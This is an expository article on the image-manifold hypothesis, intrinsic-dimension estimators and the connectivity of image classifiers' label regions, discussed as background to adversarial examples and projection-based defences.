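# The Image Manifold and the Label Regions of Classifiers

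## What is meant by an image manifold and by label regions?

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data with very many coordinates, such as photographs, lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions. Machine learning researchers use it to explain why a program can learn to recognise objects from a few tens of thousands of pictures. Since 2013, people who study the security of image classifiers (programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck") have known that a deliberate change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier return a wrong label. One explanation of these adversarial examples, based on the manifold hypothesis, is that training determines the classifier's behaviour only on the thin set where pictures lie, and the attacker moves the picture off that set. This also suggests a defence, which is to move a suspect picture back to the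 set before classifying it.

### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, has 28 × 28 pixels and is therefore a point with 784 coordinates. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 coordinates. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. If every value runs from 0 to 1, the possible images with n coordinates fill an n-dimensional cube, called image space or the ambient space. Nearly all of this cube is visual noise. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that valid face images make up only a small subset of it, and that a point picked at random doesn't look like anything recognisable.

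When a chair on a turntable is photographed through a full turn, each photograph is one point in image space. A small turn moves the point a small distance, so the photographs trace out a closed curve, as *Factorization of View-Object Manifolds for Joint Object Recognition and Pose Estimation* (2015) describes. One number, the angle, identifies any point on the curve, however many pixels the camera has. If the chair can rotate freely in space, it takes three numbers. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava, 2025) counts two more if a single lamp can also move around the chair, so the images form a five-dimensional set. The count depends on what is allowed to vary. Beaudett and colleagues restrict the light to one point source because the set of all possible lighting conditions has infinitely many dimensions. They also assume that the object has no rotational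 symmetry. A plain vase looks the same all the way round, so turning it about its axis adds no dimension.

A set in n-dimensional space is a manifold of dimension d if, near each of its points, a smooth change of coordinates can straighten it into a piece of flat d-dimensional space. A curve has d = 1 and a surface has d = 2. The number d is called the intrinsic dimension, and it counts the independent directions in which one can move while staying on the set. The codimension, n − d, counts the independent directions that leave the set. The image manifold is the low-dimensional set on or near which natural images are supposed to lie.

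Nobody knows d in advance for photographs in general, but Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, use image families whose dimension they set themselves. One is dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 greyscale drawings of a square, an ellipse or a heart, which vary in scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Here n = 4,096 and d = 4, so the codimension is 4,092. Codimension depends partly on the resolution of the images. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) constructs an example in which finer resolution raises the ambient dimension without changing the intrinsic dimension. At 128 × 128 pixels, the same sprites would still have d = 4, but their codimension would be 16,380.

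At any point x of the manifold M, the d directions that run along it span the tangent space, and the n − d directions perpendicular to those span the normal space. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, writes the decomposition as

$$\mathbb{R}^n = T_xM \oplus N_xM.$$

Every small change to the image splits into a tangent part and a normal part, whose squared lengths add up to that of the whole change. To find a tangent direction for the sprites, Koulakis and Seibold use a finite difference. They take the image of the heart turned slightly one way, subtract the image of it turned slightly the other way, and divide by the angle between the two. For random noise, the part tangent to the sprite manifold has on average only 4/4,096 of the total squared length, or about 0.1%.

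A change to an image is on-manifold if the image stays on the manifold, and off-manifold otherwise. Turning the heart is on-manifold. Pixelating or strongly blurring a photograph is mostly off-manifold, at least in the interpretation that *DRIFT* proposes. Because image manifolds curve, tangent steps have to be small to stay close to the manifold. For example, the average of two views of the chair a quarter-turn apart is a double exposure, not a view of the chair.

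Curvature also limits a manifold's reach, which is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has exactly one nearest point on it. Projection replaces an input with this nearest point.

### Three versions of the assumption

Authors who write that images "lie on a manifold" may mean any of three things, and the differences matter once measurements come in.

Taken literally, "image manifold" means that every natural image lies exactly on one manifold, with the same intrinsic dimension everywhere. No set of real photographs satisfies this, because sensor noise changes each pixel separately and so moves the image in all n directions. These small errors add up. An error of one grey level (1/255) in every coordinate moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 0.22, and a 224 × 224 image by about 1.5.

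The weaker version says that images lie near a manifold. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, make this exact through the mean squared distance from a random image x to M,

$$\mathcal{L}(M,P) = \int d(x,M)^2 \, dP(x),$$

where P is the probability distribution from which the images come. They ask whether some d-dimensional manifold, with a volume below a given limit and a reach above another, keeps this quantity under a chosen tolerance. Without the two limits the question would be empty, since a curve could wind through image space so densely that it passed close to every point, and any data whatever would pass. *An approach to Fisher-Rao metric for infinite dimensional non-parametric information geometry* (2025) has a related definition, under which almost no probability falls outside a thin layer around the manifold. A small mean squared distance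 implies this: if its value is t, at most a share t/w² of the images can lie farther away than w.

The third version replaces the single manifold with several. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) object that a single manifold has the same intrinsic dimension everywhere, whereas a handwritten 8 plausibly has more ways to vary than a handwritten 1. They propose a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. The different dimensions are new, since separate manifolds of equal dimension already count mathematically as one manifold in several pieces. They also expect the pieces to correspond roughly to the classes. One can deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but on the way from a 2 to an 8 one would probably meet shapes that are neither. A broad class may well need several pieces. In *Heuristic Framework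 for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018) also think that a union is the more likely description of empirical data.

The most defensible reading for photographs combines the near version and the union version, so that images lie close to a collection of manifolds, with one or more per class. How well the evidence supports this reading is a separate question. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* warns that machine learning researchers use the word "manifold" loosely, without guaranteeing the smoothness it implies in mathematics.

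### What the classifier divides

The victim model is the classifier that an attacker tries to fool and a defence tries to protect. For an input x, it computes L scores, f₁(x) to f_L(x), one for each class, and returns the label with the highest score. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) describe the model as partitioning n-dimensional space into regions R₁ to R_L, where R_i contains every input that receives label i. These are the label regions. Two regions meet where the scores for their labels are equal, and this decision boundary is a surface of dimension n − 1, which is 3,071 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

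The partition covers all of image space because the rule "take the highest score" gives every point a label, including television static and a photograph with its pixels shuffled. There is no region for "not an image" unless someone builds one in. Training and test images come only from the manifold M, so they provide information only about how the partition divides M into the pieces R_i ∩ M. Two models can agree on every natural image and still disagree almost everywhere else in image space.

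*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) bases its explanation on the fact that a boundary can separate two classes of data, extend beyond the data, and run very close to them there. If each class has its own manifold, a boundary can pass through the gaps between the manifolds without touching the data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes an ideal boundary of this sort, the "decision axis", which stays as far from every class as the geometry allows. Each point on it has two or more equally close nearest data points on different class manifolds. Whether a trained model's boundary is like this one or like the one Tanay and Griffin describe cannot be determined from ordinary test accuracy.

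### Small changes and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, of size at most ε, that makes the victim model mislabel x + δ. Two measures of size are common. The L2 size is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single coordinate. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, so an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

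The measures can differ widely. Shifting one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has the same L-infinity size as shifting all 3,072 by that amount, but the L2 sizes are about 0.03 and 1.74. Tanay and Griffin point out that people do not perceive the two changes as equal, so both measures are only stand-ins for "too small to notice".

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell apply the same idea to the manifold instead of to individual images. Their attacker may start from any point of a class manifold and move by at most ε. To resist this attacker, a model must classify every point correctly within a tube of radius ε around the data manifold. The manifold has a lower dimension than image space, but the tube has the full dimension, so this demands much more than accuracy on the manifold.

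Robust accuracy, the measure of that resistance, is strictly the share of test images for which no perturbation within the limit succeeds. Nobody can search every possible perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the measured figure is an upper bound, because an untried attack might fool the model on more images. One standard network in their study labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

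### An example in the plane

Two dimensions are enough to show how such a gap can arise. Let image space be the plane, with coordinates x₁ and x₂, and let all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0. The intrinsic dimension is 1 and so is the codimension. Points with positive x₁ belong to one class and points with negative x₁ to the other. The classifier returns the sign of

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

On the data line x₂ is zero, f equals x₁, and the classifier never errs.

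Take the data point (1, 0). Along the line, the boundary is at the origin, a distance of 1 away. In the plane the boundary is the whole slanted line x₁ + 10x₂ = 0, and it passes much closer. For a classifier with a straight boundary the shortest way across is the perpendicular one, a fact on which *DeepFool* (2015), a method for finding small adversarial perturbations, builds its search. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula, in which w holds the coefficients of f, here (1, 10):

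$$\eta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w = -\frac{1}{101}\,(1,\,10) \approx (-0.01,\,-0.10).$$

Its length is 1/√101, or about 0.1. A step slightly longer than this flips the label, so an attacker who can move anywhere in the plane needs about a tenth of the distance needed by one confined to the line. The step is almost entirely off-manifold, since 100/101 of its squared length is in the direction normal to the line. Projecting the altered point back onto the line gives about (0.99, 0), which the classifier labels correctly. An attacker who stayed on the line and crossed the origin would have produced a genuine member of the other class, not an adversarial example.

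The coefficient 10 is arbitrary, since any coefficient a gives perfect accuracy on the data line. The distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is 1/√(1 + a²), which is about 0.001 at a = 1,000. At a = 0 the boundary is perpendicular to the data line, and no move in the normal direction changes the label. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) uses the same perpendicular arrangement as its example of safety from normal perturbations. Tanay and Griffin prove more generally, for straight boundaries, that if the data have zero variance in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction by less than a right angle changes no label on the data. This shows that a badly tilted boundary is possible, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one.

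### From the plane to photographs

The plane was built so that the manifold account would hold. For photographs, the account consists of three claims, each of which could be false: natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, attacks move images off it, and moving them back restores the correct label.

If the first claim is false, there is no manifold to leave or return to. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a classifier may also make mistakes on the manifold that an attacker can reach by small steps along it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several earlier papers that make the second claim, and others that had already based defences on it.

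The third claim can be proved under strong assumptions. Suppose clean images lie exactly on their class manifolds, different class manifolds are at least a distance c apart, and the model classifies every point on them correctly. An image moved by less than c/2 is still closer to its own class manifold than to any other, so projecting it exactly onto the nearest manifold restores the correct label. Real defences cannot project exactly, because no one has a formula for the manifold of photographs. They instead use a purifier, a learned procedure that approximates projection and runs before the victim model. An attacker who knows the defence can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed against the purifier and the classifier together.

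## Do natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

The usual argument for the manifold hypothesis is indirect. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) takes two observations from a deep learning textbook. Pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a recognisable picture, so natural images must occupy a tiny part of image space. And slightly changing the contrast or brightness of any natural image gives a nearby image that is also natural. People often add that photographs compress well, and that software can morph one face into another through a series of plausible faces.

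None of this requires a manifold. The set of all 28 × 28 images in which every pixel is darker than mid-grey fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, or about 10⁻²³⁶, so a random draw will almost certainly never hit it. Yet its dimension is the full 784. Rarity is therefore evidence of small volume, which does not imply low dimension. Morphing shows that one can move in some directions without leaving the set, which gives a minimum for the dimension but no maximum. Any dark image can be morphed into any other along a straight line, even though the set has full dimension. Compression is better evidence, since it shows that few numbers nearly suffice to describe each picture, but different pictures may need different numbers. If every image were a weighted sum of 50 patterns from a stock of 1,000, the images would lie on a vast number of flat 50-dimensional pieces that cross one another, and a set with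 such crossings is not a manifold.

### Two estimators

Most methods that measure the dimension directly count a data point's neighbours within a given radius. The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so if the data points lie evenly on a flat d-dimensional piece, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^d. That factor is 2 on a curve, 4 on a surface and about a million in 20 dimensions. The calculation uses only the distances between images, not the number of pixels.

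Levina and Bickel turned this into a maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) in 2004. Let T_j(x) be the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Under the assumption of an even, flat piece, a random neighbour from within distance T_k lies closer than t·T_k with probability t^d. The logarithm of T_k/T_j then has mean 1/d, so the average of these logarithms over the k − 1 nearer neighbours gives an estimate of 1/d:

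$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\frac{1}{k-1}\left(\log\frac{T_k}{T_1}+\log\frac{T_k}{T_2}+\dots+\log\frac{T_k}{T_{k-1}}\right).$$

The estimate is higher when the distances to the neighbours are more alike. Neighbours at distances 0.3, 0.7 and 1 give 1.3, while neighbours at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 6.1. To get one figure for a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average the reciprocals of the local estimates and invert the result.

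TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours, to keep the neighbourhood as small as possible. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, explain that the ratio μ of the second distance to the first has a distribution that depends on d but not on how densely the points lie:

$$F(\mu) = 1-\mu^{-d}\quad(\mu\ge 1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log\bigl(1-F(\mu)\bigr)=d\,\log\mu .$$

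To estimate d, one computes μ for every image, plots the left-hand side of the second equation against log μ, and measures the slope. The median of μ is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.007 in 100.

### Why the estimates run low

Both formulas need neighbours so close together that the piece containing them is nearly flat and evenly filled. In high dimensions, no realistic number of images provides such neighbours. If N points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the one nearest to the centre is typically at a distance of about N^(−1/d). For 2,000 points, this distance is 0.02 in two dimensions and 0.68 in twenty. Reducing it to 0.1 in twenty dimensions would take about 10²⁰ points.

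A neighbourhood of this size covers much of the set. It reaches the edge, or the surface curves away inside it, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the d-th power of the radius and the estimate is too low. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux measured this effect on spheres. On a 5-dimensional sphere, 500 points were enough for both the MLE and TwoNN to come within 0.25 of the true dimension. On a 20-dimensional sphere, the MLE gave 13.5 and TwoNN gave 15.9 with 500 points, and they gave 15.1 and 16.7 with 2,000. When the same sphere was sampled unevenly, they gave only 5.7 and 6.4 with 2,000 points. This last result is probably the most relevant, because collections of photographs are presumably very uneven, with many near-duplicates of some subjects and few pictures of others.

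Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. They note that researchers usually respond by treating the estimates as lower bounds.

### The 2021 estimates for image datasets

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues first tested the MLE on pictures whose maximum dimension they controlled. They made these with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to turn a list of random numbers, 128 in this case, into a realistic picture. They set most of the numbers to zero and let only a few vary, so the dimension of the resulting set of pictures could not exceed the number left free. With ten numbers free, the estimates for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled around 10. The estimates for some other classes,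 such as coffee, stayed below 10, possibly because those pictures don't vary with all ten numbers.

They then applied the estimator to standard datasets, with several values of k:

| Dataset | Content | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 19 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 23 |
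| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 | 43 |

Even 43 is less than 0.03% of the 150,528 coordinates of a typical ImageNet picture. These figures are often used as a reference point, but the same paper gives good reasons to doubt their absolute size.

The GAN check works at ten dimensions but becomes uninformative at higher ones. With 10,000 basenji pictures and k = 20, the estimate was 27.9 for 32 free numbers, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. The pictures with 128 free numbers may vary in no more directions than those with 64, or the estimator may have had too few samples. The check can't distinguish these explanations, because the number of free numbers sets only an upper limit on the dimension. The estimates for MS-COCO and ImageNet fall in the same range where the levelling-off occurs.

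In another experiment, Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 in a chosen number of dimensions, so the altered dataset must have at least that many. With k = 5, the estimate for the unaltered images was 21. It rose to 27.6 with 256 dimensions of noise and to 196.6 with 2,560. They had expected underestimates, which they attribute to the shortage of samples and the larger variation among the images themselves. Still, images with a true dimension of at least 256 can produce an estimate below 30, so an estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 does not rule out a true dimension in the hundreds.

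The comparisons between datasets are more convincing than the absolute estimates of dimension. Learning theory predicts that the number of samples needed to learn a boundary between two classes grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the ambient dimension. Pope and colleagues trained a standard network to separate GAN pictures of basenjis from GAN pictures of beagles. At 32 × 32 pixels, raising the number of free inputs to the GAN from 16 to 128 increased the number of training pictures needed for a given error. With 128 free inputs, changing the resolution between 16 × 16 and 256 × 256 made little difference. On pairs of classes from four real datasets, the order of difficulty broadly followed the estimated dimension, although some learning curves crossed at small sample sizes. So some low-dimensional structure seems to govern how hard these datasets are to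 learn, even if its dimension is uncertain.

### Disagreement between methods

Estimates also depend heavily on the method. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 21 with the MLE, 11 with TwoNN, 7 with a method based on distances along a graph of neighbours, and 96 with a version of the MLE that tries to correct for curvature and uneven density. They preferred the MLE because the other three methods had not given the expected value on their ten-dimensional GAN images.

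Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight methods on simulated manifolds and on two sets of real images. One set has 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Researchers believe this set has dimension 3, because the camera moved in two ways and the light in one. The other set has 6,742 MNIST images of the handwritten digit 1.

| Method | 20-dimensional sphere, 2,000 points | Sculpted face | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
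| Local PCA | 19.70 | 10.05 | 15.41 |
| CA-PCA | 20.17 | 25.71 | 84.66 |
| DanCo | 19.97 | 4.00* | 9.98* |
| TwoNN | 16.74 | 3.49 | 12.98 |
| Wasserstein | 15.52 | 4.13 | 9.49 |
| TLE | 15.13 | 4.70 | 7.92 |
| MLE | 15.12 | 4.34 | 8.97 |
| MADA | 14.61 | 5.86 | 8.67 |

*Values from earlier studies that used an adapted version of the method.

Local PCA and CA-PCA, the two methods with the highest estimates for the face, are among the three best on the sphere. Both estimate dimension from the directions in which a neighbourhood varies appreciably. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that in images with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, many tiny variations add up and inflate these estimates. Without these two methods, the range for the digit 1 shrinks from 7.92–84.66 to 7.92–12.98, and for the face from 3.49–25.71 to 3.49–5.86. The "expected" range of 8 to 11 for the digit comes from earlier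 estimates, so agreement with it is partly agreement among similar methods. For the face there is an independent reason to expect 3, and every method gives a higher estimate.

Das, Iosue and Albert (2026) point out in *HomID* that such disagreement means either the manifold hypothesis is wrong or the estimators are biased. They demonstrate the second possibility on manifolds of known dimension. These manifolds look the same at every point, so uneven sampling cannot cause the errors, but they bend differently in different directions. Six common estimators mostly did worse on them than on standard test shapes such as spheres. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence against the manifold hypothesis for photographs, although these results don't show that the hypothesis is true.

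Schulte and Rügamer have a more damaging result, which concerns the layers of a neural network. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and in nearly all networks it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. Everything within distance r of a point therefore ends up within distance Lr of that point's new position, so the ball of radius Lr there holds at least as much of the data as the original ball did. It follows that the share of data in a small ball cannot shrink faster with the radius after the layer than before it. The dimension is the rate of that shrinkage:

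$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where μ(B(x,r)) is the share of the data within distance r of x. Hence the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next. The estimates do rise, in the early layers of many networks, and Schulte and Rügamer observed the same thing when they fed a network one ImageNet class at a time. They conclude that the estimates do not follow the true dimension even in relative terms. If one insists on reading every estimate as a lower bound, the photographs must have at least the highest dimension that anyone estimates in any later layer. The theorem leaves open whether photographs lie on a manifold in the first place, and the experiments with ImageNet don't test that either.

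Other estimators use diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. Removing a little noise from an image near a manifold moves the image in a normal direction, so the number of independent directions in which the model moves it gives the codimension. These estimators avoid searching for close neighbours, but their results depend on how well the model has learned the data. Das and colleagues cite studies of this kind among those whose results on real datasets disagree.

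### Noise and scale

Sensor noise moves an image in all n directions, but dimension estimates for real photographs can still fall well below n because the noise is small compared with the distances between photographs. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate adds 2nσ² on average to the squared distance between any two images. For CIFAR-10 and noise of one grey level, this amount is about 0.09, which would separate two otherwise identical pictures by 0.31.

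Suppose the two nearest neighbours would be at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 without noise. Their ratio of 2 is typical of a curve. Noise would move them to about 0.32 and 0.37, reducing the ratio to 1.13, which is typical of five or six dimensions. Neighbours at distances of 5 and 10 would keep a ratio of almost exactly 2. Separately taken photographs usually differ by much more than the noise, so estimates for ordinary datasets reflect variation at this coarse scale. With a dense enough sample, the same estimators would measure the noise instead.

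In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) measured this directly, although their pictures are video frames of scale models. The team, who work at a company that makes low-light imaging systems, filmed the same scenes under reference lighting and at five levels of night-time light, with the frames aligned to within a pixel. The estimated dimension was 2 to 3 under reference lighting, about 7 at the second night level, 20 at the third and 31 to 36 at the darkest. Frames at the third level still had a correlation of 0.88 with their well-lit counterparts, so a picture can remain clearly recognisable while noise multiplies its estimated dimension by six or more.

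More data won't solve this problem. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added slight noise to points on a helix, which is a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, and TwoNN estimated its dimension as 2.77 from 500 points and 3.01 from 2,000. They describe a dilemma in choosing the neighbourhood size, because small neighbourhoods contain mostly noise and large ones contain too much curvature. Some researchers therefore stop looking for a single true dimension and ask how many directions describe the data adequately at a chosen scale. For photographs this seems the only sensible question, and it matches the version of the hypothesis in which images lie near a manifold.

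### One manifold or many

If the dimension differs between images, the average over a whole dataset may not match the dimension of any part of it. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a finite union of manifolds has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member, whereas the usual estimators average over all points.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues tested their union hypothesis on several image datasets. According to Schulte and Rügamer's summary, images of the same class seem to share one connected region, images of different classes seem to lie in disconnected regions, and the estimated dimension varies from class to class. The hypothesis predicts this variation. But the estimates come from the same kind of estimator, and they also depend on how unevenly a class fills its region and how strongly that region curves. Classes differ in both, so their estimates can differ even when their true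 dimensions are equal. Disconnection is also hard to establish from samples, because any finite set of images consists of isolated points. We can only say that the gaps between classes look large compared with the gaps within them.

Rueff and colleagues report no evidence of a union of manifolds in their own data. But their test compared levels of lighting, and noise explained the differences, so it has little bearing on whether cats and trucks lie on separate manifolds. They also found that frames from different sequences were typically 2.44 times as far apart as frames from the same sequence, which fits with separate clusters.

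The set may also depart from a single manifold because its pieces meet at corners or cross. Neighbour counting detects this poorly. Around the point where two lines cross, the number of neighbours within a radius r is twice what it would be on one line, but it still grows in proportion to r, so the estimated dimension is still 1. The count also grows in proportion to r at a sharp corner. A low estimate is therefore little evidence that the set is smooth. This matters for the defence because an input near a corner or crossing can have two nearest points that are far from equivalent.

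### What formal tests can establish

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan devised a test that does not rely on neighbour distances. It uses an upper limit V on the manifold's volume, a lower limit τ on its reach, a tolerance ε for its mean squared distance from the data, and a constant C. Given enough random samples, the algorithm returns one of two answers, with a chosen probability of being right. Either there is a d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV, reach at least τ/C and mean squared distance from the data at most Cε, or there is none with volume at most V/C, reach at least Cτ and mean squared distance at most ε/C. In intermediate cases, both answers can be true. This proves that the "near" version of the hypothesis is testable in principle, but does not show whether it holds for photographs.

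*Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) gives a procedure that tries to certify that noisy data come from a set close to a smooth manifold. The procedure proposes an explicit manifold, then checks that its reach is at least a stated value and that every point of the manifold and of the set lies within a stated distance of the other. If either check fails, the procedure abstains. The theorem limits the probability of issuing a false certificate.

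The conditions require several measurements of each underlying point, with independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, and a guarantee from outside the data that no region of the set is too thinly populated. A photograph collection normally has one picture of each scene and no such guarantee.

Even when available, a certificate shows only that a smooth manifold lies nearby. In one simulation, the true set was a torus (the surface of a ring) with a short segment attached, which is not a manifold where the two meet. With 64 or more measurements per point, the procedure certified a nearby torus in all ten trials. In another simulation, the true set was a fractal set of disconnected points on a line. The procedure certified a solid segment in all 30 trials at a loose tolerance and in none at the two stricter ones. A separate theorem guarantees recovery of the true dimension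 as the sample grows, but its conditions concern arbitrarily small scales and can't be confirmed from a finite dataset.

Choi also ran experiments on MNIST digits and faces, but they only compare how well different methods reconstruct images, and they produce no certificate. Choi had AI assistance with the proofs and code, and states that the automated checks are not an independent human review of every mathematical claim.

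### Which version the evidence supports

Photographs contain noise, so they cannot all lie exactly on one manifold of constant dimension. The evidence favours the weaker claim that they lie near a low-dimensional set, at the scale of the differences between one photograph and another. At that scale, most methods and datasets show that ordinary photographs vary far less freely than their number of pixels allows. The small number of examples a network needs is also consistent with this claim. The dimension remains very uncertain. For varied photographs, the measurements justify little more precision than "at least some tens, possibly hundreds". A union of manifolds is more plausible than a single manifold, mainly because classes seem to differ in dimension and lie apart, but the evidence for a union is weaker than the evidence for low dimension.

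The uncertainty about d matters little to the explanation of adversarial examples. If the true dimension of ImageNet were 430, ten times the highest estimate in the table of datasets, the codimension would still be 150,098, and an attacker could use that many independent normal directions. The projection defence, however, requires a unique nearest point on the manifold, and so a reach larger than the attacker's perturbation. None of these estimates for photographs measures the reach.

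## What shape are the label regions of an image classifier?

The image manifold is a thin set, whatever its dimension, but the victim model labels every point of image space. The label region for "cat" could be thousands of separate pockets, one around each cluster of cat photographs, or one large piece that also contains many images that look nothing like a cat. The difference matters for adversarial examples, such as a dog photograph that the model labels "cat" after a faint change. The altered photograph might sit in a tiny pocket of its own, which would make the error a local defect, or it might lie in the same piece as the real cat photographs, which would mean that the cat region extends almost to the original dog photograph.

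### Paths inside a region

A region is connected if a continuous path joins any two of its points without leaving the region. Fawzi and colleagues devised a test of this in 2017 and extended the work in a 2018 conference paper, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. Their algorithm takes two images with the same label and tries to build a path out of straight segments:

1. Compute the label at closely spaced points on the straight line between the two images. If every point has the right label, the line is the path.
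2. Otherwise, take the midpoint of the line, which is the average of the two images. If its label is wrong, find the smallest change that gives it the right label, and move it by that change.
3. Repeat the procedure on the line from the first image to the new midpoint, and on the line from there to the second image.

The checked points lie about a ten-thousandth of the original distance apart.

Fawzi and colleagues ran the algorithm on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, using 1,000 pairs for each of three kinds of image pair. One image in each pair was an ordinary photograph. The other was a second photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else adversarially perturbed to get that label, or random noise perturbed to get it. The algorithm found a path between the images in every pair, and results were similar on three other architectures.

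The algorithm never failed on the pairs with an adversarial endpoint, though it would have failed on many of them if adversarial examples usually lay in isolated pockets. When 1,000 randomly drawn pairs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Isolated pockets may still exist, but attacks of this kind seldom produce examples in them.

The paths were also nearly straight. They had ten intermediate points on average and were only 0.01% longer than a straight line between their ends. A path of that length can't stray from the line by more than 0.7% of the line's length. If two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a quarter of the brightness range in each colour value, they are about 97 apart, counting the brightness range as 1. The path then stays within 0.7 of the line, which is about half the distance an image would move if every value changed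 by one grey level.

Small detours suffice because step 2 is an adversarial attack. It searches for the smallest change that gives the midpoint a chosen label, and ordinary networks are so easy to attack that an invisible change moves almost any blend of two images into the region. The sensitivity that makes adversarial examples possible therefore also makes the region easy to connect. A model that resisted small perturbations would require larger detours, and its regions might be disconnected, but these experiments did not include such a model.

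The evidence is not proof, because the label could change between two neighbouring checkpoints. In 2017 Fawzi and colleagues wrote that a path "always exists". In the more cautious 2018 version, they concede that they have no formal certificate, but they consider the sampling conservative because common training methods discourage sharply bent boundaries.

A connected region need not be convex, so the straight line between two of its points may pass outside it. Fawzi and colleagues found that a random mixture of two images with the same label keeps that label about 80% of the time, so the straight line leaves the region for at least a fifth of pairs. Mixtures of five or more images usually lose the label. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same pattern under the stricter condition that the loss (a measure of how badly the model's scores fit the label)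 stays low along the path. The straight line between two inputs of one class generally crosses a barrier of higher loss, but optimisation finds a simple, partly straight path around it.

### Loops and holes

A connected region can have a hole, as a flat ring does. A loop drawn around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, every loop is the edge of some disc, possibly crumpled, that stays inside the region.

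Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, try to construct such discs. They join four images that share a label into a closed loop, using the path algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. Keeping the loop fixed, they stretch a four-sided patch across it and compute the label on a grid of points. If any point has the wrong label, they cut the patch into four smaller patches and push any new corner with the wrong label back into the region, using steps modelled on DeepFool.

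A patch passes if every grid point has the right label. It also passes if its four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of one another, averaged over all colour values. If patches still fail after 14 rounds of subdivision, the loop counts as unresolved.

They filled all 6,000 loops they tested, one for each of the 1,000 classes in each of six ImageNet networks, and no loop needed more than ten rounds. The first patch already passed for 41.5% of loops in Swin-T, a recent transformer, but for only 6.5% in DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network. The average filling had about 4,500 patches for Swin-T and about 24,000 for DenseNet-121.

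A perfect record is informative only if the procedure can fail, so Swaminathan and Akgün also ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. The region is a ring in two coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070. The procedure left the loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but missed the hole and accepted the loop when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. In a denser check of two ImageNet fillings, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label, and the other six lay in patches that the procedure had accepted on size alone.

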